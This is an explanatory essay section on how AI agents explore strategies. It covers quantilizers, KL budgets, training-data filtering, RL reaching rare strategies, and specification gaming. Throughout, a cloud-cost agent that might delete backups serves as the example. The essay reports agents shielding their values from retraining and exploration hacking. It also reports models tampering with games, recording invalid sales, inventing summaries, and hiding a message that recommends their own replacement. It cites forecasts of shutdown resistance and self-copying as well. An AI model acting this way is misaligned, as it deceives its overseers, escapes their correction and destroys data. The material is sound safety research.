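Gwern added that model-free training can itself produce a planner. Suppose a network learns that the left of two levers gives a reward, and the reward then moves to the right lever. A simple network keeps choosing left until further training changes it. A network that is given its past rewards can learn to switch after about five failures, with no further training. Both networks come from the same training method, but the second follows the reward when it moves.

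In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free methods that adjust the policy directly. In 2025 he conceded that he hadn't understood how pretraining on text could already give a language model thoughts about reward. Training on human ratings might then reinforce those thoughts, and he said that only evidence could settle the question. The original argument is therefore weakest for language-model agents, which may have read about reward buttons well before they are trained with rewards.

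### Avoiding experiences that would change one's values

In a comment on Turner's argument, Byrnes described another way an agent could leave some of its options unexplored, one that requires foresight. The steps are roughly as follows.

1. In the agent's early training, reward almost always comes with completing the task.
2. The agent comes to want to complete the task, rather than to want reward.
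3. It becomes capable enough to predict that some situations would give it reward without the task, and that the experience would change what it wants.
4. It avoids those situations, because its present goal would suffer if it stopped caring about the task.

An agent might deliberately leave some options unexplored, which Byrnes compared to his own decision to avoid highly addictive drugs. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) calls this deliberate incomplete exploration and gives the example of never smoking a cigarette. A person who refuses cigarettes may know that smoking would feel good and refuse partly for that reason, whereas the bandit learner that abandons a good option hasn't learned how good that option is.

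The objection about agents that plan is much weaker here, because the third step requires planning. Byrnes said he was mostly thinking of agents that use a model of the world and keep learning as they act.

Another commenter doubted the first two steps, which work if seeking reward and doing the task differ only in a few extreme situations, such as when an AI seizes control of its own reward. But an AI that learns from human ratings can almost always get slightly more reward by working out what will please the rater. It would meet these small differences throughout training, so it couldn't avoid them by staying away from a few dangerous situations. Byrnes answered that other features of training could still favor doing the task, even if seeking reward brought slightly more of it. The outcome would depend on the details of the training method.

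For the cloud agent, the extreme case might be a simulated company where deleting the backups earns a large reward. An agent that wanted to protect the company's data could refuse to try deleting them. It would have more trouble refusing in a training run that gave a little extra reward, thousands of times, for removing one more old snapshot.

### Which values the narrow search protects

An agent that limits its own exploration protects whatever values it already has. Byrnes notes that this is good from the programmers' point of view if they like those values, and bad if the values need correcting. For example, a cloud agent that cares about the company's data has a reason to avoid training that would teach it to delete backups, while one that cares only about the bill has a reason to avoid training that would teach it to protect them. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026)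 found that researchers can train language models to steer their own exploration during training and so influence the outcome.

Byrnes thinks a capable agent will, as a strong default, try to keep its current goals, because changing them would usually make it less likely to achieve the ones it has now. For example, someone campaigning against nuclear weapons would refuse a meditation course that promised to leave them content with the world as it is. But Byrnes doesn't think this is inevitable, since people often accept that their wishes will change with age, and some are glad of it.

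The values an agent would protect may depend on the order of its training, and perhaps even on its random initialization. Byrnes is more worried about vague values. An agent may learn "be helpful" from familiar cases and then face a situation where different parts of that idea conflict. If it has stopped its values from changing, training may no longer be able to correct its interpretation.

Deliberate avoidance also requires the agent to know roughly what it is avoiding. The cloud agent can't decide to avoid "ways to profit from losing the backups" without knowing that such ways might exist. It has rejected a whole group of plans without working out the details, so its restraint is only partly a blind spot. If the agent examines its reasons, it will keep avoiding those plans only if it still agrees with them.

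An agent that cares only about the bill may never reach that point. The optimizer's curse gives it a reason to avoid plans that only appear to save money, but deleting the backups really would save $3,000 a month.

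## Limits placed on search on purpose

Developers can limit an agent's search themselves instead of relying on the agent to do it. They can keep the agent's behavior close to what trusted people would do, leave dangerous knowledge out of its training data, or restrict it to approved strategies. Each of these methods also makes the agent less useful.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to agents that always carry out the highest-scoring plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over plans, such as how often people would choose each one. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of those plans at random. With q = 0.1, the cloud agent would act like a careful engineer whose plan scored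 in the top tenth.

Restricting the choice to the top fraction makes each plan there up to 1/q times as likely as before, and every other plan impossible. So for any plan,

probability under the quantilizer ≤ trusted probability / q

Multiplying both sides by the harm the plan would do, and adding up over all plans, gives Taylor's bound:

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ expected harm from the trusted distribution / q

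The bound doesn't require anyone to specify the harm. If careful engineers hardly ever destroy backups by any method, it covers deleting them, setting their retention to zero days and letting contracts lapse. This avoids the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem, in which an agent switches to a plan that its programmers forgot to ban.

Suppose the trusted distribution gives disastrous plans a total chance of one in a billion. With q at 1 in 1,000, the risk is at most one in a million per decision. Over a million decisions, the bounds add up to 100%, so they no longer limit the total risk. If the risk were exactly one in a million each time, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%.

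Making a quantilizer more capable usually means lowering q, which raises the bound on its risk. If the engineers' disastrous plans happen to score highest, the risk equals the bound.

| Fraction q | Average saving per month | Risk of disaster per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | $1,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $1,880 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 100 | $2,330 | 1 in 10 million |
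| 1 in 1,000 | $2,680 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $3,470 | 1 in 1,000 |

Going from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 gains $450 a month, and going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 gains only another $350, but each step multiplies the risk by ten. At 1 in a billion, everything the agent carried out would be a disaster.

Repeated decisions can also combine into a harm that no single decision would cause. Suppose the agent decides each day whether to delete one of 20 backup snapshots, and engineers would delete any given one half the time, so they would delete all 20 about once in a million. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 that makes each decision separately can delete a snapshot every day, so losing all 20 becomes certain. If it chose one plan for all 20 days, the same q would at most double the risk, to two in a million. But choosing whole plans requires a trusted distribution over everything the agent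 might do for weeks, which is much harder to obtain.

The bound is also useless if ordinary plans are already risky. If engineers lose vital data in one plan out of a thousand, an agent with a q of 1 in 1,000 could lose it every time and still be within the bound.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that quantilization's guarantee depends on what the score leaves out. Suppose half of the engineers' plans bring an unmeasured gain of a million dollars and the other half an unmeasured loss of the same size. The average unmeasured effect is zero, but the top-scoring plans might all come from the losing half. The guarantee holds only if there is a limit to how large the unmeasured gains can be.

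Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games with deliberately misleading scores. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. An agent trained only on that reward leaned over and fell. A quantilizer that imitated the top 1% of about 3,800 recorded attempts did much better than plain imitation. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation, even in a pinball game where the theoretical guarantee applied. In all three tasks, quantilizers still beat the agents trained only on the misleading reward.

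### A budget for straying

Developers of language models commonly use a softer limit. During reinforcement learning, they penalize the model for moving away from a base policy, which is typically a model that predicts what people would write. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which is the average of

ln(agent's probability / base policy's probability)

over the actions that the agent itself chooses. The unit is the nat. An agent that always takes an action with a base probability of p has a divergence of ln(1/p), so always deleting the backups when the base probability is one in a million costs 13.8 nats.

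*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under such a penalty. That policy follows the exponential formula from the previous section, with the base probability as the prior. An action that the base policy would never take still has zero probability, but a large enough reward can make any other action common.

A limit on KL divergence restricts the average change across plans, whereas a quantilizer restricts the change for every plan. With a limit of 10 nats, an agent could raise the probability of deleting the backups from one in a million to about 76%. A quantilizer with the same divergence has a q of about 1 in 22,000 and could raise it only to about 2%. Even a limit of 1 nat would let the KL-limited agent delete the backups almost 10% of the time.

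These figures assume that the base policy gives harmful actions a suitably low probability. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a base policy that predicts well may not do so. They studied an ideal case in which the base policy learns by watching trusted people. Like AIXI, it considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express and favors shorter programs.

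1. Some hypothesis has predicted the people well so far, for example "they act like careful engineers".
2. Another hypothesis is "they act like careful engineers until the account has more than 1,000 machines, and then they cut the bill by any means".
3. If the account has never had that many machines, both hypotheses fit all the evidence equally well. If the extra clause adds 20 bits to the program, the second hypothesis keeps about a millionth of the weight of the first.
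4. When the account passes 1,000 machines, the agent can act as the second hypothesis predicts. This costs it about 20 bits, or 14 nats, once, however long it goes on cutting the bill.

Cohen and colleagues proved a general version. After any event that has never happened before, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible score while staying close to the predictor. How far it must move from the predictor depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that can describe the event, the agent's goal and the score it aims for. In this theorem, an untested hypothesis lets the agent leave the policy its developers trusted, whereas Leike and Hutter used one in their dogmatic prior to keep AIXI on a single policy forever.

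More training data hardly helps. It rules out simple events that have already happened, but new ones keep occurring, and the simplest new event becomes more complex extremely slowly. The agent can exploit what the predictor couldn't rule out. If engineers never delete live backups but the predictor assigns deletion a probability of one in a million, an agent that copies the predictor exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the predictor and an infinite divergence from the engineers.

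Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on Mixtral, an openly available language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral played the student and also served as the base policy. The agent had a budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation.

The agents often learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and because the silences were short, there was room for many replies. The agents used much of their budget early in the conversation to establish the silence, and continuing it used very little more. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared the transcripts, it rated the untrained base model above the 20-nat agent in 89% of cases and above the 10-nat agent in 85%.

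With 10 nats, the agent can fully adopt behavior that the base policy would show about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that real teachers would respond with repeated silence even that often, so the predictor probably overestimated how likely this was. The experiment supports part of the argument, since a simple but unlikely pattern took few nats to exploit. But it involved only a few training runs and a harmless failure, and the theorem assumes a predictor that no real computer could run.

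Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious predictor as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis that is still plausible. If engineers would never delete the backups under one plausible hypothesis, the deletion gets a probability of zero. When the hypotheses disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. If the true description of the engineers is among the plausible hypotheses, an agent that stays close to this predictor stays at least as close to the engineers.

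The agent asks for help less often over time, but it may have to ask whenever something new happens. Nobody knows how to build a practical version of this agent for language models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a simpler form of caution to systems that generate several answers and pick the one with the highest score. It lowers the scores of answers that look unusual, because the scorer is most likely to misjudge them.

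### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning what a harmful plan requires. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology knowledge related to biological weapons, using a harmless substitute for the dangerous information. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase.

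The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on questions about the removed topics, but just as well on unrelated questions. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further, on relevant scientific papers. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier defenses, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps.

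One of those defenses, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of a forbidden topic, which hides the model's knowledge without removing it. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text soon undid this. The same fine-tuning didn't improve the filtered models' answers, because they had learned little about the topic in the first place.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They think good training material may be a bigger obstacle, because the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

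Supplying the information directly was much easier. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the supplied text, but none of the defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. An agent with a search tool could therefore find and use much of what its training left out.

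More recent work suggests that filtering can become more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping related biology. They hid individual medical tokens instead of dropping whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Dropping whole documents reduced the equivalent compute by a factor of about 30, and both factors were smaller for smaller models.

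The largest model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and got slightly worse at biology. But it could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford used this ability to train it to refuse medical questions, and it refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same training. The same ability could help an agent notice what it doesn't know and look it up.

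### Working out what is missing

A filter can remove every statement of a fact but leave clues to it. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether language models can put such clues together. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers from the unnamed place. The model could then identify City 50337 as Paris and name food that people eat there. No training example contained the answer, and the model didn't write out any reasoning.

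The models were unreliable, especially on more complex tasks, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. This suggests that filtering may work less well on larger models, whereas Rathi and Radford found that it works better on them. However, their largest model was probably far too small to do much inference of this kind, and they removed most of a field, which leaves fewer clues than removing a single fact. Neither result shows how well filtering would work on today's largest models.

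It can be hard to remove every trace of a subject from a biological model by filtering its training data. *ViroBench* (2026) tested a DNA model trained on no virus sequences. The model was still highly competitive at classifying viruses, probably because the genomes of other organisms contain remnants of ancient viruses. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also found signs of filtered-out knowledge in a biological model's internal activity.

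O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that come from a small share of documents. It seems to work less well for general tendencies, such as writing toxic text or going along with harmful requests. Deleting backups requires no rare knowledge. The cloud agent has to know how to delete files to clear out old logs, and the storage provider's manual explains retention periods. Filtering could keep an agent from learning a difficult laboratory technique, but it could hardly keep the cloud agent from learning how to destroy backups without also making that agent useless.

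### Permitted and forbidden lists

A filter that removes flagged documents works like a forbidden list, since everything that nobody flagged gets through. A developer can instead permit only what somebody has approved, so that anything the person writing the list forgets is kept out.

Forgetting to permit a safe action usually costs less and is easier to correct than forgetting to forbid a harmful one. Suppose the company permits the agent only to shut down idle machines and compress old logs, which together save $6,000 a month. Moving rarely used files to a cheaper region would safely save another $1,500 a month, but the company loses those savings until an engineer adds the action to the list. If the company instead listed only forbidden actions, the agent could move the files at once. It could also set the retention period to zero days if nobody had thought to forbid that, and the company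 might not discover the omission until a disk failed.

Permitted actions can still combine into a harmful plan. The company might allow the agent to move old files to an archive and to delete archived files that nobody has opened for 30 days. The agent could then delete the backups by archiving them first. Requiring people to approve whole plans would prevent this, but 50 permitted actions can form about 10³⁴ 20-step plans, so people can review only the few the agent proposes.

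Broad categories make a list of permitted actions more useful but bring back some of the problems of a list of forbidden ones. If the list allows "removing unneeded files", an agent trying to cut costs has a reason to count backups as unneeded. A stricter rule could permit removing only files that closely resemble approved examples, but the agent would leave many useless files alone because they looked slightly unusual.

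The kind of protection also depends on where the company enforces the list. If the agent's planner generates only permitted plans, the agent has a deliberate blind spot for all other plans. That blind spot lasts only as long as the agent can't change the list or get another program to plan for it. If a separate system blocks unapproved commands, the agent can plan to delete the backups but can't carry out the plan.

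For routine work such as cutting cloud bills, a list of permitted strategies may exclude little of value, because engineers already know most of the good ones. The loss is much greater in research, where the most valuable strategies may be ones that nobody has tried. Cohen and colleagues accept a similar loss for agents that stay close to human behavior, which they expect to be "decently-superhuman" at best. People can approve new strategies as they come up, but if the agent proposes 200 a day and each takes an hour to review, the company needs 25 reviewers working eight-hour days.

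## Whether reinforcement learning takes a language model beyond its prior

A language model favors familiar strategies even without a list of permitted ones. Pretraining on text gives it a probability for every possible continuation, and so for every plan it could write down or carry out by typing commands. These probabilities are the model's prior over strategies. The cloud agent's base model learned from what engineers write, so it might propose deleting live backups only once in a million runs.

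Developers then use reinforcement learning to make rewarded attempts more probable, and researchers disagree about how far this can take a model from its prior. A standard language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so the dispute is about how improbable a strategy can be before training fails to find it.

### When every attempt fails

In mathematics and programming, software can check an answer automatically and give it a reward of 1 or 0. A common training method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same problem several times, say eight, and gives each attempt an advantage of

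(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If one attempt out of eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so training pushes the model strongly toward the success. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens most on the hardest problems, where the model most needs a new approach.

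In groups of eight attempts, a winning strategy with a probability of 1 in 1,000 turns up in about one group in 125, and one with a probability of 1 in a million turns up in about one group in 125,000. The cloud agent might therefore go through a whole training run without deleting any backups. But if it deletes them once and the simulator rewards the smaller bill, deletion can quickly become common.

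### Where the base model overtakes the trained one

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 is roughly the share of problems the model can solve at all.

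The mathematics experiments mainly compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, to versions of them trained with reinforcement learning. The six problem sets ranged from school exercises to competition questions. Other experiments covered programming and problems that involve images.

The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts at each problem.

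| Model | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| Trained | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

Training has nearly tripled the accuracy, but the model has almost lost the ability to solve problem B.

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions. In one set, the base model usually failed 25 questions but sometimes solved them, and 24 of these had at least one sound solution. On a set of competition problems, the trained model solved almost nothing that the base model couldn't. For two of the competition problems they checked, the trained model's answers were also highly probable under the base model. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes existing lines of reasoning easier to sample without adding new ones. By contrast,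 training a model on worked solutions from a stronger model expanded what it could solve.

But pass@k can't detect very small probabilities. A strategy with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has about a 0.3% chance of appearing in 256 attempts. If training raised that probability to 1 in 10, the strategy would look new. Yue and colleagues also used a common setting that samples only from the most probable next words, up to a combined probability of 95%. A solution that needs a word outside that group can't appear at any k, so the setting acts as an inexact pruning rule.

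### Which crossovers hold up

Limits on answer length can also distort the comparison. Base models tend to write longer answers, so a limit cuts off more of their answers, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, found that one base model reached a limit of about 8,000 tokens in 30.6% of attempts, while its trained version did so in 12.2%. Of the nine public models Yang examined at the usual limits, only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and that crossover was no longer supported after a correction for running many tests.

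Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters did fall behind their base model, at some point between 11 and 63 attempts. The results did not support the conclusion that the two models with 7 billion parameters fell behind.

One of the small models came from ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project that trained its model for much longer than usual. Its researchers argued that earlier training runs had been too short to show new abilities. The model still had a crossover in Yang's test, but the longer training did change its abilities. The base model had solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all.

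The same split appeared more widely. Problems that a base model had solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts typically became two to seven times easier if the trained model could still solve them. The trained model stopped solving 2% to 3% of solvable problems, which accounted for the losses. On these it kept giving the same wrong answer, often the base model's most common mistake. It still failed on most of these problems when Yang gave it up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

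Reinforcement learning can therefore create blind spots as well as remove them. The cloud agent might settle on shutting down idle machines and stop proposing to delete the backups. But these results don't show how a developer could choose which strategies training will drop.

### Familiar steps in a new order

A strategy can be new as a whole even if every step in it is familiar. As with the ten-step plans in tree search, making each step moderately more likely makes the whole plan far more likely, so training on shorter tasks can lead a model to produce a plan it was never rewarded for.

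Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* with simple functions that transform strings of text. They first taught a language model the individual functions, then trained it on combinations of them with reinforcement learning. The model learned to apply combinations it had never seen, including longer ones than it had practiced. The ability also carried over to a different task for which the model knew only the individual skills. Training the model to predict the same data word by word had none of these effects.

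For most language models, nobody can rule out that a seemingly new strategy was already in the pretraining data. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) avoids this problem with a model pretrained from scratch on an artificial language. The basic steps in this language replace a symbol with a string or turn the string back into the symbol, and the pretraining data contained none of the shortcuts that the study later analyzed. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports that in such a setting, a model trained with reinforcement learning and rewarded only for correct final answers solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

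Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found something similar in Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to build expressions with structures that didn't appear in training, but still struggled with some lopsided ones.

Other experiments found narrower gains. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning made models much better at the math skills they practiced, but their accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new kind of solution. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts. A model that had every separate skill but had not already seen examples of two-part problems made no progress.

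The results of *Select and Improve* conflict with those of Yuan and colleagues, and nobody has fully explained the difference. In practice, a developer can supply the missing examples. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part ones from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training agents on such multi-step tasks because practicing skills separately may not be enough.

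The cloud agent gets plenty of this practice, because its ordinary work includes finding and deleting files that no running program uses. Deleting the backups combines the same two skills.

### Rewards for novelty and help from a teacher

Developers can also train a model to try unfamiliar approaches. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, added a bonus for answers that differ from the model's other answers. They measured the difference using the model's internal activity while it writes, so the bonus favors different ideas more than different wording. The reward becomes

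1 or 0 for correctness + β × novelty

where β sets the size of the bonus. Under this formula, eight failures on the same problem no longer have equal rewards, so training can push the model toward the more unusual ones.

On one set of competition problems, a model trained with this novelty bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved in 256. It also kept up with its base model when both were given many attempts, and its answers were much less typical of the base model. In the experiments, the bonus rewarded any kind of novelty, so a cloud agent trained with it would have a reason to try something with the backups simply because its other attempts had left them alone.

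Cai and colleagues instead interrupted reinforcement learning to train the model on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems that it had rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points above that of the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The new approaches came partly from the teacher, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone would produce them, but it does show that a model may need little outside information to get past a gap. For the cloud agent, a few engineers' accounts of clearing out old backups might be enough.

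In experiments up to late 2026, ordinary reinforcement learning on hard problems mostly strengthens what the base model already does, and sometimes makes the model lose rare solutions. It can also combine known skills into strategies that the base model would almost never produce, especially if training includes some combinations of skills or rewards exploration. Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and leading companies' training runs may go further.

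### One run and ten million runs

Even if training never raises a strategy's probability, the strategy can appear through repetition alone. If it has probability p in each of n independent runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a strategy with a probability of one in a million, this gives the following chances.

| Runs | Chance of at least one appearance |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
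| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | Over 99.99% |

A developer who tests the cloud agent 1,000 times will almost certainly see no deletion. At 95% confidence, a clean result rules out only rates above about 1 in 330. If 10,000 companies each run the agent 1,000 times, the developer should expect about ten deletions. Each company can truthfully report that its own agent seems never to think of the backups, but the agents taken together do not have this blind spot.

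Training also consists of many runs. At the original rate, a model that makes a hundred million attempts in situations where the deletion is possible will delete the backups about a hundred times. Each rewarded deletion raises the rate for later attempts.

### Forecasting rare behavior

Testing a model as often as its users will run it is usually too expensive. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to estimate the risk from a much smaller test. The method relies on prompts differing in how likely they are to trigger a behavior. An average rate of one in a million could mean that every prompt carries the same tiny risk, or that one prompt in a million triggers the behavior every time.

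For each test prompt, the method measures the probability that the model will show the behavior, even if the behavior doesn't appear in the test. The highest of these probabilities, p, grows with the number of prompts, n, and −ln(−ln p) tends to rise in a straight line with ln n. The method fits this line to the ten riskiest test prompts and extends it to larger n.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts triggers a deletion once in a million runs, or 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the developer can predict, before any test run has deleted anything, that the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will trigger a deletion about once in 460 runs, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60.

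Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. They also forecast how often different standing instructions would lead a Claude model to choose power-seeking, resistance to shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The average error for the worst instructions was about 5 percentage points. These tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently in open-ended work.

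The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, while popular models handle billions of requests. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, which attackers may not do.

A tester also has to specify which behavior to measure. The cloud agent's developer can compute the probability of a particular delete command without waiting for the agent to use it, but that number doesn't include the chance that the agent will delete the data by setting the retention period to zero days. Jones and colleagues had the same problem, because the probability of one fixed sentence doesn't count other sentences with the same meaning. The forecast is therefore most useful for harmful strategies that people have already thought of.

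### A counterexample that brute force would miss

Repetition also has limits, because a strategy with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ won't appear in any number of runs that people could afford. A model needs a better route to reach it, and recent work in mathematics shows that AI systems can find such routes.

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Roughly, it held that if such a map is reversible near every point, then a single polynomial map reverses it everywhere. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on July 20, 2026 that he had found a counterexample in three dimensions using the company's Fable 5 model. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification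 of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

The counterexample takes only minutes to check. A calculation shows that the map is reversible near every point. But it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, so it is not reversible as a whole.

Finding the map is much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls it "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". The map consists of three polynomials. By Tao's count, a general polynomial of their degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, while 1,299 equations have to hold at once. If each coefficient could be any whole number from −12 to 12, the counterexample's range, there would be about 10⁵⁰³ maps to try.

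A strategy that is hopelessly improbable as a random string of symbols can be much easier to reach as a combination of known ideas. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* reconstructs the map from the multiplication of simple polynomials. A linear polynomial times a quadratic one gives a cubic. Most cubics have three different linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic. This explains why the map can send three points to the same place. Mathematicians worked out this explanation afterward, and Fable may have taken another route, but the reconstruction shows that the map can be built from known ideas.

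This is strong evidence against relying on the number of possible strategies to hide a harmful one, but much weaker evidence about reinforcement learning. Fable's pretraining, its later training, the computation it used on the problem and the people who worked with it may all have contributed to the success. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to give Fable's base model the same problem, tools and number of attempts. We also can't tell from a single success how many attempts fail.

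The search also had a clear target. Alpöge's announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question, and anyone could check a proposed answer quickly. Many harmful strategies lack these advantages, because nobody asks for them and their benefits may take months to appear. Deleting the backups is an exception, because it is one way to meet a company's open-ended request to save as much money as possible, and the savings will appear on the next bill.

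## Whether more capable language-model agents find strategies nobody intended

An agent asked to make a company's bill as low as possible could lower it by deleting the backups, which the company didn't intend. Researchers call a model's action specification gaming when it scores well on the measure that developers or users chose but isn't what they intended. Most recorded cases do far less damage than deleting backups would, but they are the closest examples that researchers can count, and they show how often agents find and use unintended strategies.

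### Cheating at games

Some early tests used board games. *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Bondarenko et al., 2025) showed language models exploiting flaws in a chess task. In *Winning at All Cost* (2025), Malmqvist set models against a perfect tic-tac-toe player, which nobody can beat within the rules. Some models tampered with the game instead of playing it. When told not to lose, models often quit.

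Comparing models in a single game is weak evidence about capability, because the models also differ in their training data, rewards and safety training. Hints make the comparison even harder to interpret, because a model that cheats only after a hint may not have thought of cheating before, or may have taken the hint as permission.

### Eight everyday tasks

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents a broader set of eight tests. In one, a model can meet its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, one of the articles the model has to summarize is missing, but an invented summary passes because the automated check covers only the format. In a third, an email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing the assistant.

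Every leading model in the study gamed most of the eight tests at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. These three models date from 2025 and are much less capable than current ones.

To isolate the effect of training, one study compared four pairs of open models, each pair being the same model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed the tests more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. If the earlier model gamed them 10% of the time, for example, the later one would do so 13% to 27% of the time. The average increase was 301% on coding tests and 43% on the others, perhaps because much of the training consisted of coding problems.

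Part of the increase came from ability. Before training, the models struggled with the more complicated tasks, and they couldn't cheat on tasks they couldn't get through. The trained models also wrote more often about facts that made cheating possible, for example that an entry could score well even though its task description was missing. The training appears to have reduced a blind spot, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't tell whether the trained models noticed such facts more often or only mentioned them more often.

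More reasoning at the time of use had a weaker effect. All six models in this comparison gamed the tests more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model had at least one test where more reasoning reduced cheating. On the sales test, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales when they reasoned more, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. Extra reasoning can help a model find a loophole, but it can also lead the model to decide against using it.

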